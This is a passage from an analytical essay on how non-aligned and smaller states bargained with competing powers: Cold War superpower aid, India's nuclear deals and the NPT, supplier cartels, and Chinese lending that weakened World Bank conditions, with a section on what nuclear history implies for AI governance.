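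Washington was still trying to buy votes in the 1980s. A 1986 law allowed the president to restrict aid to states that routinely opposed American positions at the United Nations. Devpolicy Blog's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) presents the episode as an example of how little control aid gives a donor, partly because recipients can find other donors.

### How much the superpowers paid, and for what

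Meyer and Wesseler combine CIA reports on about 4,000 communist aid projects with the US government's record of its loans and grants. Their data cover 1955 to 1985 and countries outside both blocs, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Of the 113 countries that received aid from either superpower, 72 received it from both at some point. The average recipient got about 1.5% of its GDP a year from the United States and 1% from the Soviet Union, which together came to more than a tenth of its government's budget. The median recipient got about half as much.

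A simple auction, in which only the winner pays, does not explain why both superpowers paid. Meyer and Wesseler treat alignment as a matter of degree. A country makes many separate decisions, and each superpower pays to influence some of them. In their model, aid is highest when the two superpowers could do about equal harm to a country by cutting off its trade. Aid is lower when one dominates, because the weaker superpower has little chance of winning anything and the stronger faces no competition.

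To test this, they divided the period into five-year blocks and compared total aid with the gap in trade leverage and the square of that gap, using 557 to 577 observations. A negative coefficient on the square means that aid falls as either superpower becomes dominant. The coefficient was negative in all four versions of the test and statistically significant in three. Mexico, which depended heavily on American trade, received very little American aid, as did Mali, which traded a good deal with the Soviet Union and hardly at all with the United States. Egypt and Jordan were among the largest recipients.

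This is the best statistical support for the view that rivalry raised payments. The result holds when the analysis compares each country only with itself in other years, so permanent features such as location cannot explain it. Wars might explain it, because they make a country more important to both superpowers and can also disrupt its trade.

However, the test does not compare non-aligned states with allies, because the CIA classification that Meyer and Wesseler use counts nearly every country outside NATO and the communist world as non-aligned. That includes Iran, which had joined the Baghdad Pact, a regional alliance with Britain. Meyer and Wesseler's figures for three countries give some idea of how much difference courting both sides could make.

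| Aid in 1960–64, as a share of US GDP | From the United States | From the Soviet Union | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.021% | 0.039% | 0.060% |
| India | 0.112% | 0.030% | 0.142% |
| Iran | 0.021% | 0.001% | 0.022% |

Egypt received no more from the United States than Iran did, but it came out ahead because it also received aid from Moscow. Three countries are too few to prove much, and India's large total was spread across a much larger population. Still, the comparison suggests that a state could gain from the rivalry even if neither superpower offered it more than it gave its own allies.

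Lee (2022), in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War*, compares the kind of aid that neutrals and allies received, not the amount. He studied the 123 countries that received American economic aid between 1955 and 1970, and read 466 diplomatic documents to classify those whose alignment was not clear from a treaty. He measured unconditional aid as money that went straight into a government's budget under the American food aid programme. Neutral and non-aligned states, including Egypt and India, had more of it in their aid programmes than allies did. Lee argues that this was because Washington wanted its allies to develop so that they could resist communism, but wanted neutral governments to like the United States.

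Earlier scholars found that the United States used aid to reward its allies. Lee points out that most of them used data from the 1970s onwards, after many of the early programmes for allies had ended. Their finding and Lee's could each be right for the period studied. Whether neutrality brought a state more money overall remains unsettled. Lee's result is compatible with Engerman's account of growing conditions on India, because India could have had easier terms than an ally such as Pakistan and still have faced harder ones in 1966 than in 1956.

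The superpowers gained little alignment from their aid. Lundborg (1998), in *Foreign Aid and International Support as a Gift Exchange*, found in data for 1948 to 1979 that both used aid to win political support and that recipients gave support to attract aid. Meyer and Wesseler estimated how much alignment the aid produced, using votes in the UN General Assembly as the measure. Donors often give aid to countries that are drifting away from them, so a simple correlation between aid and votes would be misleading. Meyer and Wesseler therefore look at changes in a superpower's aid to the rest of a region, which should not depend on the politics of any single recipient. They expect these changes to matter more to countries that had previously received a large share.

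By this method, doubling American aid moved a neutral country about 1% of the way towards the position of an average NATO member. Soviet aid had a similar effect. The Aswan dam increased Soviet aid to Egypt by 25–40%, but this explains only about 2% of Egypt's shift towards Moscow in the late 1950s. The dam may have done more to stop Egypt from drifting back, since Egypt's voting hardly changed after 1960. States could also offer a superpower a base or a listening post, which might have been more valuable to it than UN votes.

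Aid that shifts a country's alignment only slightly can still be worth more to a superpower than it costs. Meyer and Wesseler use each superpower's spending to estimate how much it valued a country's alignment. For Egypt in 1960–64, their figures imply that the United States paid about an eighth of what the resulting shift was worth to it. The estimate assumes that Washington spent the optimal amount and gave aid only for political reasons. They cite another method, based on military spending, that gives values four to five times lower, which would raise Egypt's share to about half. On either estimate, Egypt could in principle have charged more. One possible reason it did not is that, as in an auction, the most the losing bidder would pay set the price.

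American and Soviet aid moved in opposite directions during détente, the easing of superpower tension around the 1970s. American aid fell as a share of GDP throughout the Cold War, and the Nixon administration made major cuts in Latin America in 1969. Soviet aid, most of it military by then, grew sharply in the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union had reached nuclear parity and its leaders felt entitled to the same influence abroad as the United States. The two governments were limiting their nuclear arsenals but had not agreed to stop competing for influence in other states.

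Meyer and Wesseler also simulate how China would respond to the removal of USAID, the American aid agency that Washington has since closed. They start from aid in 2015–19 and rely on estimates from the Cold War, not observations of Chinese behaviour. In the simulation, China would cut its own aid in most countries, by around 5–10% in much of Africa, because it could hold its position there with less aid. It would give more to a few states that had been close to the United States, such as Liberia, because it would now have a chance of winning them over.

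### Neutrality and the need for protection

Historians disagree about how much freedom non-alignment gave a state. The older, more flattering view is that India stayed equally distant from both superpowers, controlled its own policy and could negotiate with each. Engerman thinks India's dependence on aid undermined that control. Others emphasise security, since a government with a dangerous neighbour needs weapons and perhaps a protector, and cannot keep changing supplier while it waits for a better price.

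The superpowers' attitudes to neutrality also affected what non-aligned states could obtain. Rakove shows that American policy under President Eisenhower was more tolerant of neutrality than its reputation suggests. Under a January 1955 strategy paper, the United States was to base aid on a country's willingness to resist communist expansion and not insist on formal alignment. But Eisenhower still expected neutral states to side with the West morally, and he and his secretary of state saw little advantage in pleasing them if it unnerved allies. The historian H.W. Brands argues that Eisenhower was pragmatic towards India, Egypt and Yugoslavia, while critics such as Robert McMahon think he mistook nationalism for communism. Rakove finds both views tenable, because the private policy was often milder than the public rhetoric.

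Yugoslavia benefited from a milder form of superpower rivalry, in which Washington was content for Moscow to lose an ally without gaining one itself. Yugoslavia was a communist state that broke with the Soviet bloc in 1948. Steele notes that the United States welcomed the break, although nobody in its government expected Yugoslavia to join the West. A state in that position can gain from the rivalry without promising the other superpower anything.

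Steele's account of India and Pakistan supports the emphasis on security. India was large enough to keep out of the blocs. Pakistan felt vulnerable because India was larger, more populous and wealthier, and from 1954 it signed a series of military agreements with the United States and its allies. In exchange, it provided airfields for American spy planes and sites for listening posts. American arms for Pakistan gave India a reason to look elsewhere for weapons.

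In October 1962, Chinese troops attacked India in the Himalayas. The following month Nehru asked Washington for a dozen squadrons of fighters, two squadrons of bombers with American crews and a radar shield for India's cities. China ended the fighting before the United States could respond. Kennedy and Macmillan, by now the British prime minister, saw a chance to use military aid to tilt India towards the West, but Steele finds that their governments never managed to define how they wanted its non-alignment to change. Without that definition, they had no way of telling whether India had given them what they wanted in return for the aid.

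One clear demand from the two Western governments was that India not buy MiG-21 fighters from the Soviet Union, a sale they had been trying to stop for most of 1962. Of all India's Cold War bargains, this came closest to one over restraint, since the West wanted India to go without a technology that only the Soviet Union was offering. India had little reason to hold back, because it had an open border dispute with China and a willing supplier. It went ahead with a MiG agreement, in what Engerman calls the mistaken belief that the aircraft would help to deter China.

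States that leaned towards a superpower did not always obey it. India intervened in East Pakistan in 1971 against Soviet advice, and the Soviet Union ignored India's concerns when it invaded Afghanistan in 1979. In the Horn of Africa, the United States and the Soviet Union switched sides between Ethiopia and Somalia, each dropping the government it had supported and backing the other one. *U.S. and Soviet foreign aid during the Cold War* (Broich, 2017) calls the two countries classic examples of pawns, but also finds that recipient governments could use aid to carry out as much of their own agenda as possible.

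Egypt's largest recorded increase in aid came after it stopped balancing between the superpowers. It distanced itself from Moscow in 1972 and in 1978 signed the Camp David accords, which led to a peace treaty with Israel. American aid then rose more than fivefold, according to Meyer and Wesseler, far more than Soviet aid had risen with the dam. The United States was paying for Egypt's promise not to fight Israel as well as for its change of sides.

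## Nuclear restraint: what states were paid, and when they refused

Nuclear bargains are closer to AI restraint than the Cold War bargains over votes and bases, because in them an outside power wants a state to go without something. From the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union competed to supply civil nuclear technology. By the late 1960s they were working together to stop other states from using it for weapons. India dealt with both powers in both periods, and declassified papers show much of what it asked for and how they responded.

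### Reactors from competing suppliers

President Eisenhower announced the Atoms for Peace programme in December 1953. It offered countries civil nuclear help in exchange for giving up the bomb, and Moscow soon started a similar programme. Scholars disagree about what the superpowers hoped to gain. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, Watson Institute, 2019) argues that Soviet attempts to shame Washington prompted Atoms for Peace. Washington then used the programme to keep its client states loyal and attract new ones, and Moscow tried to offer more.

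*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) puts more weight on the superpowers' fear of nuclear proliferation than Colgan and Miller do. Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden could all build nuclear facilities and were willing to sell them with few reservations, so the superpowers entered the market to influence what buyers got and on what terms. Colgan and Miller's account implies that the superpowers supplied reactors mainly to secure loyalty, while Gheorghe's implies that they also sought restraint. Either motive gave buyers bargaining power.

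Competition between suppliers lowered prices and improved the equipment on offer, but the effect that mattered most for weapons was on the conditions suppliers set for its use. To get material for a bomb, a state needs an enrichment plant, which raises the share of fissile uranium, or a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A reactor alone is not enough. Suppliers could refuse to sell these plants, and they could demand safeguards, meaning inspections and records that show whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. But a supplier that insisted on safeguards might lose the contract to one that did not.

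India used this competition well. It signed an agreement with France in 1951 and let other Western suppliers know that it was talking to several governments. A British official worried that his country was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain provided the designs for India's first research reactor. The British designs were better than the French one and gave India more control over the technology. That July, Bhabha, India's atomic energy chief, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up another reactor near Bombay. Indian officials neither confirmed nor denied that they had a Soviet deal, and later volunteered details of what Moscow could provide.

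Canada supplied India's second reactor, CIRUS, under a 1956 deal, and the United States supplied the heavy water. Gheorghe finds that Washington gave India a better financial package, better technology and better terms than Moscow would have. American firms built India's first nuclear power stations, and one of them helped design its first reprocessing plant. India first produced plutonium in 1964. The Canadian reactor and the American reprocessing technology were both essential to India's nuclear test in May 1974.

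India therefore gained much from the rivalry, but the deals did not secure its restraint, since they left it better able to make a bomb. Each superpower sold to India partly because it feared the other would do too little to prevent an Indian weapon. A supplier that sells to keep control needs lasting conditions, and rivalry made these harder to impose.

In 1960 India wanted a nuclear power station, and Macmillan had personally asked Nehru to accept safeguards on it. Nehru answered that they were onerous and discriminatory. India would accept a universal system, but it proposed no inspections of its own plants and offered only an oral promise to use natural uranium peacefully. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), the British diplomat Viscount Hood told American officials in July that Moscow had publicly said it would not require safeguards on a power reactor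 for India. The French would not commit themselves either way.

British manufacturers wanted the contract, and Hood's government feared that the Soviet Union would become India's only nuclear supplier. One option he described was to let British and American firms bid without requiring safeguards. The Americans did not want to give up safeguards until they were certain they had no alternative, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the new UN-linked inspection body, was about to discuss its own safeguards system.

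The two governments decided to keep their conditions, according to NonProArchive's *Page 44 from FCO 371_149472* (2023), a summary of a British record. Bhabha asked whether the conditions would deter some companies from bidding. He saw some merit in safeguards on fissile material, but not on the equipment. The Soviet position had made one Western government consider dropping its conditions, but India still did not get the unrestricted sale it wanted.

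India's public position was also firmer than its private one. According to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960), from April, Bhabha had told American officials that Canada and India had found a formula for the CIRUS reactor that let the Canadians verify their own fuel rods. The Canadian embassy asked the Americans to keep the agreement strictly confidential. Prestige seems to have been a large part of India's objection, so a supplier could get more from India in a quiet bilateral arrangement than under a public rule.

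States inside an alliance could bargain in the same way. Romania, a Soviet ally, couldn't get a power reactor from Moscow, so it played Britain and France off against each other and bought a British research reactor in 1966. By 1967 it was also planning a reprocessing plant, and its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania would probably build nuclear weapons if it could. Moscow then tried to hold Romania back by selling it a nuclear power plant. Romania got this better offer because Moscow wanted restraint, and after it had found other suppliers and hinted at a bomb.

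### India asks both superpowers for protection

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, two years after its war with India. President Johnson said the same day that states without nuclear weapons could count on strong American support against nuclear blackmail. The American ambassador in New Delhi, Chester Bowles, had already proposed a quiet understanding that would protect India as the United States protected Japan. India held back. According to Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001), which draws on American records, India's ambassador in Washington explained that non-alignment ruled out turning an informal offer of American help into a firm defence agreement.

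A promise from both superpowers would avoid that difficulty. In 1967, while governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent her secretary, L.K. Jha, to explore the idea. He went to Moscow in February and again in April, then to Paris, Washington and London. *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'* (Jha 1967), a top-secret note of 2 May, gives the fullest account of his mission.

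Jha had given the State Department a paper setting out India's terms. India wanted the guarantee to cover nuclear blackmail as well as attack, and to come from as many nuclear powers as possible, including at least the United States and the Soviet Union. The guarantors should respond as soon as a threat began to develop. If an attack came, they should act promptly and go to the UN Security Council afterwards. The guarantee should apply whatever the merits of the dispute between attacker and victim.

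Moscow sent a draft declaration after the first round of talks and revised it when India objected. The revision met two of India's main criticisms by covering threats as well as attacks and by not making action wait for the Security Council. But it said only that the council's nuclear members "will have to act immediately", whereas India wanted the Soviet Union to say that it would act. The revision also added a mention of the NPT.

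Washington gave no written answer. It had an older draft of a UN resolution, which did not specify what the nuclear powers would do. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told India's ambassador that the administration preferred to avoid anything that needed new Senate approval. Jha suggested that the nuclear powers make declarations and that the UN General Assembly then endorse them. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was inclined to like the idea.

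Jha also wrote a compromise draft that combined Soviet and American wording with a categorical American commitment to prompt and effective action. He wanted Washington to go beyond its earlier position, and he showed American officials both Soviet texts when they insisted. Moscow then told India that the draft was unacceptable but gave no specific objections.

India wanted a promise from both powers, because a promise from only one would have compromised its non-alignment. The power willing to promise less therefore set the limit on what India could get. Showing one power the other's offer did not play them off against each other, because neither could win India from the other by offering more.

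Jha did not expect either superpower to accept a legal obligation beyond those it already had under the UN Charter. Even a categorical obligation would not be reliable, he wrote, because a government that did not want to act could always find an excuse. He also thought a promise to every non-nuclear state would have to be much weaker than a promise to India alone. He expected both superpowers to respond to a Chinese nuclear attack on India in the near future "guarantee or no guarantee", and French officials agreed. If he was right, India already had some of the protection it was asking for, so a formal guarantee would have added less than it seemed to.

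It is not clear what India was ready to give in return. In April 1967 the newspaper Dawn reported a senior Indian official as saying that India would renounce nuclear weapons if the major nuclear powers gave it effective protection, and would not sign the treaty otherwise. But Haksar (1967), an official in the prime minister's secretariat, denies in a briefing for her, *Draft Reply to Starred Question No. 341 on L.K. Jha*, that India had promised to sign in exchange for a guarantee. India had not yet seen a full draft of the treaty but already expected to object to many of its features.

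Gandhi gave a third version in April 1968, when she told the Canadian high commissioner that she had sent Jha only to find out what her predecessor had discussed, since he had left no records. The State Department's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968) reports her account, which is hard to reconcile with a written list of terms for a guarantee. By then the attempt to get a guarantee had failed, and she may have preferred not to describe Jha's mission that way. Frontline also questions how serious India was, partly because India never offered a text of its own. Jha's note contradicts that point, although he called his draft purely personal.

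Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed guarantees in June 1967. Gromyko wanted to link them to the NPT, while Rusk preferred a Security Council resolution to anything that would need a two-thirds vote in Congress. In September India's deputy prime minister, Morarji Desai, told Rusk that he doubted such assurances would work. A report in Dawn that month blamed Moscow for rejecting a joint guarantee that Washington had been ready to consider. Jha's note supports only half of this account. According to the note, Moscow had refused India's strongest draft but had put its own offer in writing, and Washington had not.

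The two powers eventually made the same offer to every state. On 17 June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made identical declarations in the Security Council, which endorsed them in a resolution two days later. India abstained, as did Algeria, Brazil, France and Pakistan.

### Why India refused to sign

Protection was only one of India's demands. In an April 1968 cable published by Varadarajan (2008), Vikram Sarabhai, who had succeeded Bhabha, listed four changes the treaty needed before India could consider signing. The nuclear powers had to freeze their arsenals completely. Either every country or none should be free to make nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as engineering. Security guarantees had to be stronger, and safeguards had to apply equally to all signatories.

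The United States would not let other countries have peaceful nuclear explosives, because the same device could serve as a bomb. It proposed instead to provide the explosions as a commercial service. IDSA's *NPT@50* reports that Indian representatives called this "atomic apartheid" and that India had wanted guarantees in the treaty itself. Gandhi told the Canadian high commissioner that the treaty merely fixed the division between nuclear haves and have-nots. She saw no advantage in it for India and would not rest her country's security on promises that others might break.

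Both superpowers wanted India to sign the treaty, so its refusal can't be explained by one shielding it from the other. Jha met the strongest pressure in Moscow, where officials used "very strong words" in favour of the treaty. He found no such pressure in Washington, London or Paris. Haksar later saw a "growing convergence of interest in Washington, Peking and Moscow" in keeping India under pressure, according to The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'*.

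The earlier competition made this refusal possible. By 1968 India already had a reactor and a reprocessing plant that competing suppliers had helped it to get. By withholding further help, the two powers could slow India's programme, but they could not remove its option of continuing without them. In Verdier's model, the states that would lose most by signing remain outside the treaty. India fits this description well because it had a nuclear-armed neighbour, valuable facilities and no alliance.

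Washington was also unwilling to offer much in return for restraint. *The Making of a ‘Ship-to-Mouth’ Nuclear Power* (2014) argues that the Johnson administration made nonproliferation a priority but would not take the steps needed to keep India from deciding to build a bomb. South Asia had become less important to the administration, and its officials believed that India would eventually build a bomb anyway, so they had little reason to make concessions for a promise they expected India to break.

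This does not mean that India had decided to build a bomb in 1968. According to the State Department record, a senior Indian diplomat told the Canadians in confidence that he had found no programme that could quickly turn to weapons and nobody in authority seriously interested in one. His account is hard to reconcile with earlier reports in American files that India's cabinet had ordered preliminary work. At the least, India wanted to keep the option open, and the treaty would have closed it in return for assurances that Gandhi did not believe.

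### What the treaty gave to the states that signed

Governments signed the NPT in July 1968, and it took effect in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to accept safeguards. Article IV promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and Article VI committed the parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate towards disarmament.

Canada tried to persuade India that these were serious concessions. In an aide-memoire to Gandhi, which the American embassy attached to its report, Canada described the disarmament clause as a clear declaration of intent. It argued that demanding specific cuts would delay the treaty indefinitely because the nuclear powers could not agree on any. It added that states that felt cheated could press their case at review conferences or leave on three months' notice (Scher and colleagues propose four times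 as much notice for AI). The nuclear powers would also provide peaceful nuclear explosions at nominal cost, without charging for the research behind them.

The treaty did not give non-nuclear states a binding guarantee of protection, a freeze on existing arsenals, or equal inspection. The United States and Britain volunteered to accept safeguards on their peaceful facilities, but the treaty did not oblige them to. As Jha told McNamara, the treaty put the whole burden of disarmament on the states without nuclear weapons. Sondhi records an Indian argument that no nuclear guarantee could make non-nuclear states secure and only disarmament would remove the threat.

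Article IV's promise of civil nuclear technology was worth more than Article VI's promise of disarmament negotiations, since a state could check whether reactors and training arrived. But suppliers had been competing to sell civil technology for more than a decade before the treaty, so for many buyers it confirmed access they already had. In return, signatories now had to accept inspections of a kind that India had avoided by bargaining with each supplier separately.

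The group had many members, but it could not bargain with one superpower by turning to the other. Washington and Moscow wanted the same thing on this question, in line with the collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe. A state could refuse to sign, but neither superpower would offer it a rival treaty with better terms. The group therefore won concessions more because the treaty needed many signatures than because the superpowers were rivals.

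### When suppliers stopped competing

India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed both superpowers. The following year they began to organise the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on common export rules. Under its guidelines of January 1976, members were not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, but they could still sell reactors with safeguards. France and West Germany had opposed joining but gave way under pressure from Washington and Moscow.

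South Korea met this common front almost immediately. The United States had begun reducing its military presence abroad in 1969, and President Park Chung-hee responded by seeking at least the means to build a bomb quickly. His government approached Canada for heavy-water reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. US intelligence analysts estimated that South Korea could have a weapon within ten years.

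The Ford administration at first thought it would have to offer something in return, and proposed a multinational reprocessing centre. South Korean officials welcomed the idea because they hoped to use it to play the suppliers off against each other. When the Americans realised this, they turned to the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw its offer if it was compensated. Canada threatened to deny South Korea Canadian reactors unless the French deal ended, and Washington threatened to withhold funds for reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, and by 1981 it had abandoned the effort.

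The compensation in this bargain went to France, the rival supplier, rather than to South Korea, which gave up the technology. In the terms of the auction model, Washington paid France to stop bidding, which left South Korea with little it could demand payment for. However, the case does not isolate the effect of the suppliers' agreement, because South Korea also depended on the United States for its defence and might have yielded to American threats even with a French offer still open.

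Gheorghe looks for the same effect across the whole market, using records of who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up, seven did so by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one after that. The slowdown fits her argument that a cartel of suppliers limits what buyers can obtain, but is weak evidence for it. The first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union themselves, and she does not study why states want the bomb, so part of the slowdown may have come from falling demand. She also counts the rivalry as intense until 1974, although the superpowers had agreed on the NPT by 1968.

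Two of Gheorghe's exceptions show the limits of a cartel. North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan, which had stayed outside the suppliers' group. Pakistan itself had used smuggling networks. Gheorghe concludes that sanctions and threats were unlikely to stop a determined buyer as long as one willing supplier remained.

Pakistan also had the leverage that Hal Brands noted, which required no Soviet offer. In the 1980s Washington needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bell (2023) lists Pakistan, Israel and South Africa among the countries with which the United States made deals to keep nuclear arsenals unacknowledged. Pakistan thus kept its weapons and gave up only the open display of them, which was less than the United States wanted. Such leverage lasts only as long as the other power remains a threat in the same place, however well the state bargains.

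Ukraine inherited nuclear weapons on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up, so it did not need a supplier, and by 1994 there was no superpower rivalry for it to exploit. Bell counts it among the states that American policy persuaded. By Verdier's formula, such a state can still ask for something because it has already avoided most of the cost of building the weapons, though it may still have to pay to maintain and control them. A rival supplier matters much less to it than to a state that lacks the capability.

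### Where the nuclear comparison fails for AI

AI researchers often draw on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology or its governance. One of them, "Chips for Peace", is named after Eisenhower's programme. It proposes sharing the benefits of AI with countries that join in regulating frontier systems, and restricting other countries' access to essential inputs. Hatz defends such comparisons, mainly as a source of concepts and warnings, but the reviewed works also identify differences between AI and nuclear technology that would change the bargaining.

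When France withdrew its offer of a reprocessing plant, South Korea did not get one, because a plant is a large physical object. The United States and China could not withdraw an open-weight model in this way, because software can be copied, so they would have to start dealing jointly before the release of any model they wanted to withhold. Hatz cites work by Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips but concede that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

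The comparison works better for compute, which even a downloaded model needs. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect than nuclear material. Many researchers doubt that inspectors could verify limits on AI as they have verified nuclear limits. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, however, thinks the problem could become manageable if inspectors focused on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance.

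Private firms own most of the leading AI technology, while governments controlled nuclear weapons technology from the start. Private companies did play a part in the civil nuclear trade. British companies pressed to bid for India's power station, and the American firm Vitro International helped design India's reprocessing plant, apparently without needing a US licence. But companies generally needed official approval to export, so Gheorghe could treat each exporting state as one supplier. A deal between Washington and Beijing over AI would also require each government to control companies that can publish a model worldwide in a day.

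AI also has mainly civil uses, and they are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could forbid sales of one part of the technology and allow sales of another, so a country without enrichment or reprocessing could still buy reactors for electricity. With AI, the same chips and often the same model can serve a hospital, a factory or a weapons programme. Scher and colleagues try to separate the uses by limiting the size of training runs, but a state that stayed under the limit might lose useful civil systems as well as dangerous ones. It would then be giving up more than most states did when they gave up the bomb, and it could reasonably ask for more in return.

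The United States and China may also not share the fear that brought the nuclear suppliers together. Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb did, but governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues, like Nuti, link the superpowers' cooperation to their mutual vulnerability. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would require. Until then, a third state could expect competing offers of AI technology, as India could with nuclear technology in the 1950s.

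## Chinese finance and telecoms as a second option since 2000

When the Soviet Union collapsed, governments seeking development money lost the main alternative to Western lenders. Over the next two decades, China became a new one. Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, puts Chinese official finance at about $547 million in 2000, far below what the United States or the World Bank provided. By 2009 it had reached around $70 billion, more than either. Over half of the Chinese money from 2000 to 2014 was lent on near-commercial terms and so was not aid in the usual sense.

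The World Bank, whose largest shareholder is the United States, attaches policy conditions to many of its loans. In 2002, for example, Peru had to agree to privatise its electricity generation company. China's stated policy is not to interfere in a borrower's internal affairs, though its loans usually require the borrower to hire Chinese firms. Policy conditions make a loan less attractive to a borrower, so if a second lender strengthens borrowers' bargaining position, the World Bank can be expected to ask for fewer reforms. The Bank has some reason to give way because, according to research that Maroof cites, its staff are commonly judged by how much of the money set aside for their region they lend.

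### Loans that governments turned down

The best-known case is Angola. As its civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) planned to help pay for reconstruction. They wanted Angola to open its markets, publish more about its finances and stop borrowing against future oil sales. Hernandez (2015), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, recounts how China then offered $2 billion against exactly that collateral, repayable over 17 years at 1.5 percentage points above the market's benchmark rate. Angola took it and rejected the reform programme. By 2010 China had committed about $14.5 billion. But Angola also had oil revenue and may not have needed the Chinese loan in order to refuse the IMF, as Swedlund (2017) points out in *Is China eroding the bargaining power of traditional donors in Africa?*

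Governments can also turn to a second lender other than China, even one that offers less money than the first. After President Hosni Mubarak fell in 2011, Egypt turned down $3 billion it had agreed with the IMF and the World Bank, which wanted more open public finances and better-targeted subsidies. Immediately afterwards, Qatar and Saudi Arabia offered a $1 billion grant without conditions, and Egypt accepted the smaller sum to avoid the reforms.

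The Democratic Republic of the Congo could not refuse so easily. In 2008 it negotiated a $9.2 billion deal with China, equal to at least 90% of Congolese GDP, that exchanged mining rights for roads and other infrastructure. Signing it would have disqualified the country from large-scale debt relief by the World Bank, the IMF and Western governments. The Congolese government cut the infrastructure loan to $3 billion and withdrew the mining assets it had offered as collateral. The Western lenders did not need to outbid China, because they could withhold the debt relief that the Congo wanted.

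A new source of money allowed Angola and Egypt to refuse their first lenders, but neither case shows the first lender improving its offer to win the borrower back. Economists have compared the conditions in hundreds of World Bank loans to find out whether lenders did that more generally.

### World Bank conditions on countries with Chinese aid

Hernandez calculated the average number of conditions per World Bank project in each of 54 African countries for each year from 1980 to 2013. The Chinese figures start in 2000 and come from AidData, a research group that collected media reports because China does not publish its aid by country. Hernandez used a statistical model to relate the number of conditions to Chinese aid in the previous year. The model controlled for permanent differences between countries, changes that affected all of them in a given year, and factors such as debt, growth and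 voting with the United States at the United Nations.

Countries with more Chinese aid received World Bank loans with fewer conditions. Aid from large Western donors had no such effect, and after 2000 more French or British aid was associated with more conditions. This difference supports competition as the explanation, since Western governments help run the World Bank and seldom offer a borrower a rival loan for the same project.

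The result for China depends somewhat on which other variables the model includes. Each p-value in the table is the probability of an estimate at least as far from zero as the one reported if Chinese aid made no difference.

| Version of Hernandez's test | Estimated effect of Chinese aid | P-value | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All control variables | −0.153 | 0.02 | 126 |
| Fewer control variables | −0.101 | 0.20 | 140 |
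| All controls, plus aid from three Arab donors | −0.150 | 0.07 | 87 |
| Fewer controls, plus aid from three Arab donors | −0.157 | 0.03 | 97 |

The size of the effect is unclear. According to the abstract of the published article, Hernandez (2017), every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid brings 15% fewer conditions. That would be an enormous effect, and the tables in the 2015 version do not seem to support it. The tables label the estimates as changes in the number of conditions, but the text converts them into percentages as if they were changes in the logarithm of that number. The same conversion produces the claim that a 1% rise in French aid brings 219% more conditions, which is not credible.

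If the tables are labelled correctly, the main estimate means that a country whose Chinese aid rises about 2.7-fold gets 0.15 fewer conditions per World Bank project. That is a reduction of 1% or 2%, since the Bank's projects in Africa carried an average of 20 or more conditions in most years until 2007 and 7.6 in 2013. Starting to receive Chinese aid would have a larger effect. China gave the average low-income African country $47 million a year. If the model measures aid in single dollars and the effect is constant, going from nothing to that sum would remove two or three conditions per project. That would be a noticeable reduction, but the borrower would still face most of the World Bank's conditions.

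Several things could bias even this smaller figure. The count gives every condition the same weight, so replacing five easy reforms with one painful one would look like leniency. Angola is missing because the World Bank's database has no conditions for it. A government that refuses a loan altogether is also missing for that year, so the method measures better terms only among states that still borrowed. China may also prefer countries that the World Bank would have treated gently anyway, perhaps because their prospects were improving. Using the previous year's Chinese aid makes it less likely that the World Bank's conditions caused the aid, but it does not rule out a common cause of both.

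One finding also contradicts the study's theory. Hernandez expected richer borrowers to gain most, since they have more lenders to choose from, but the effect of Chinese aid was significant only in low-income countries. He attributes this to China giving these countries about 30% more, which may have made up for their weak position. Aid from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates followed the expected pattern, with middle-income borrowers getting fewer conditions, but the pattern disappeared after 2000. Hernandez suggests that the two Gulf donors had begun to coordinate with the World Bank, which would be a mild form of joint dealing.

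Maroof repeated the test for 132 countries between 2001 and 2014, using a better version of the AidData records. She separated prior actions, which a government must complete to get the money, from benchmarks, which only track progress. More Chinese finance was again associated with fewer prior actions in Africa, while she found no statistically significant link in other regions. The African result holds under a stricter definition of a condition, but it may reflect something particular to Africa, which received more than 38% of China's finance.

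A government may also care more about which conditions it avoids than how many. In *Negotiating over Transparency*, McLean examined 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017 and looked separately at reforms that could threaten a government's hold on power, such as open budgets and independent courts. She gauged whether a borrower could credibly turn to China by how similarly the two voted at the UN and how many Chinese projects the borrower already had. Pakistan had 280 Chinese projects by 2017, with new ones every year. Argentina had 67, and none before 2007, so for most of the early 2000s it could hardly have threatened to turn to China.

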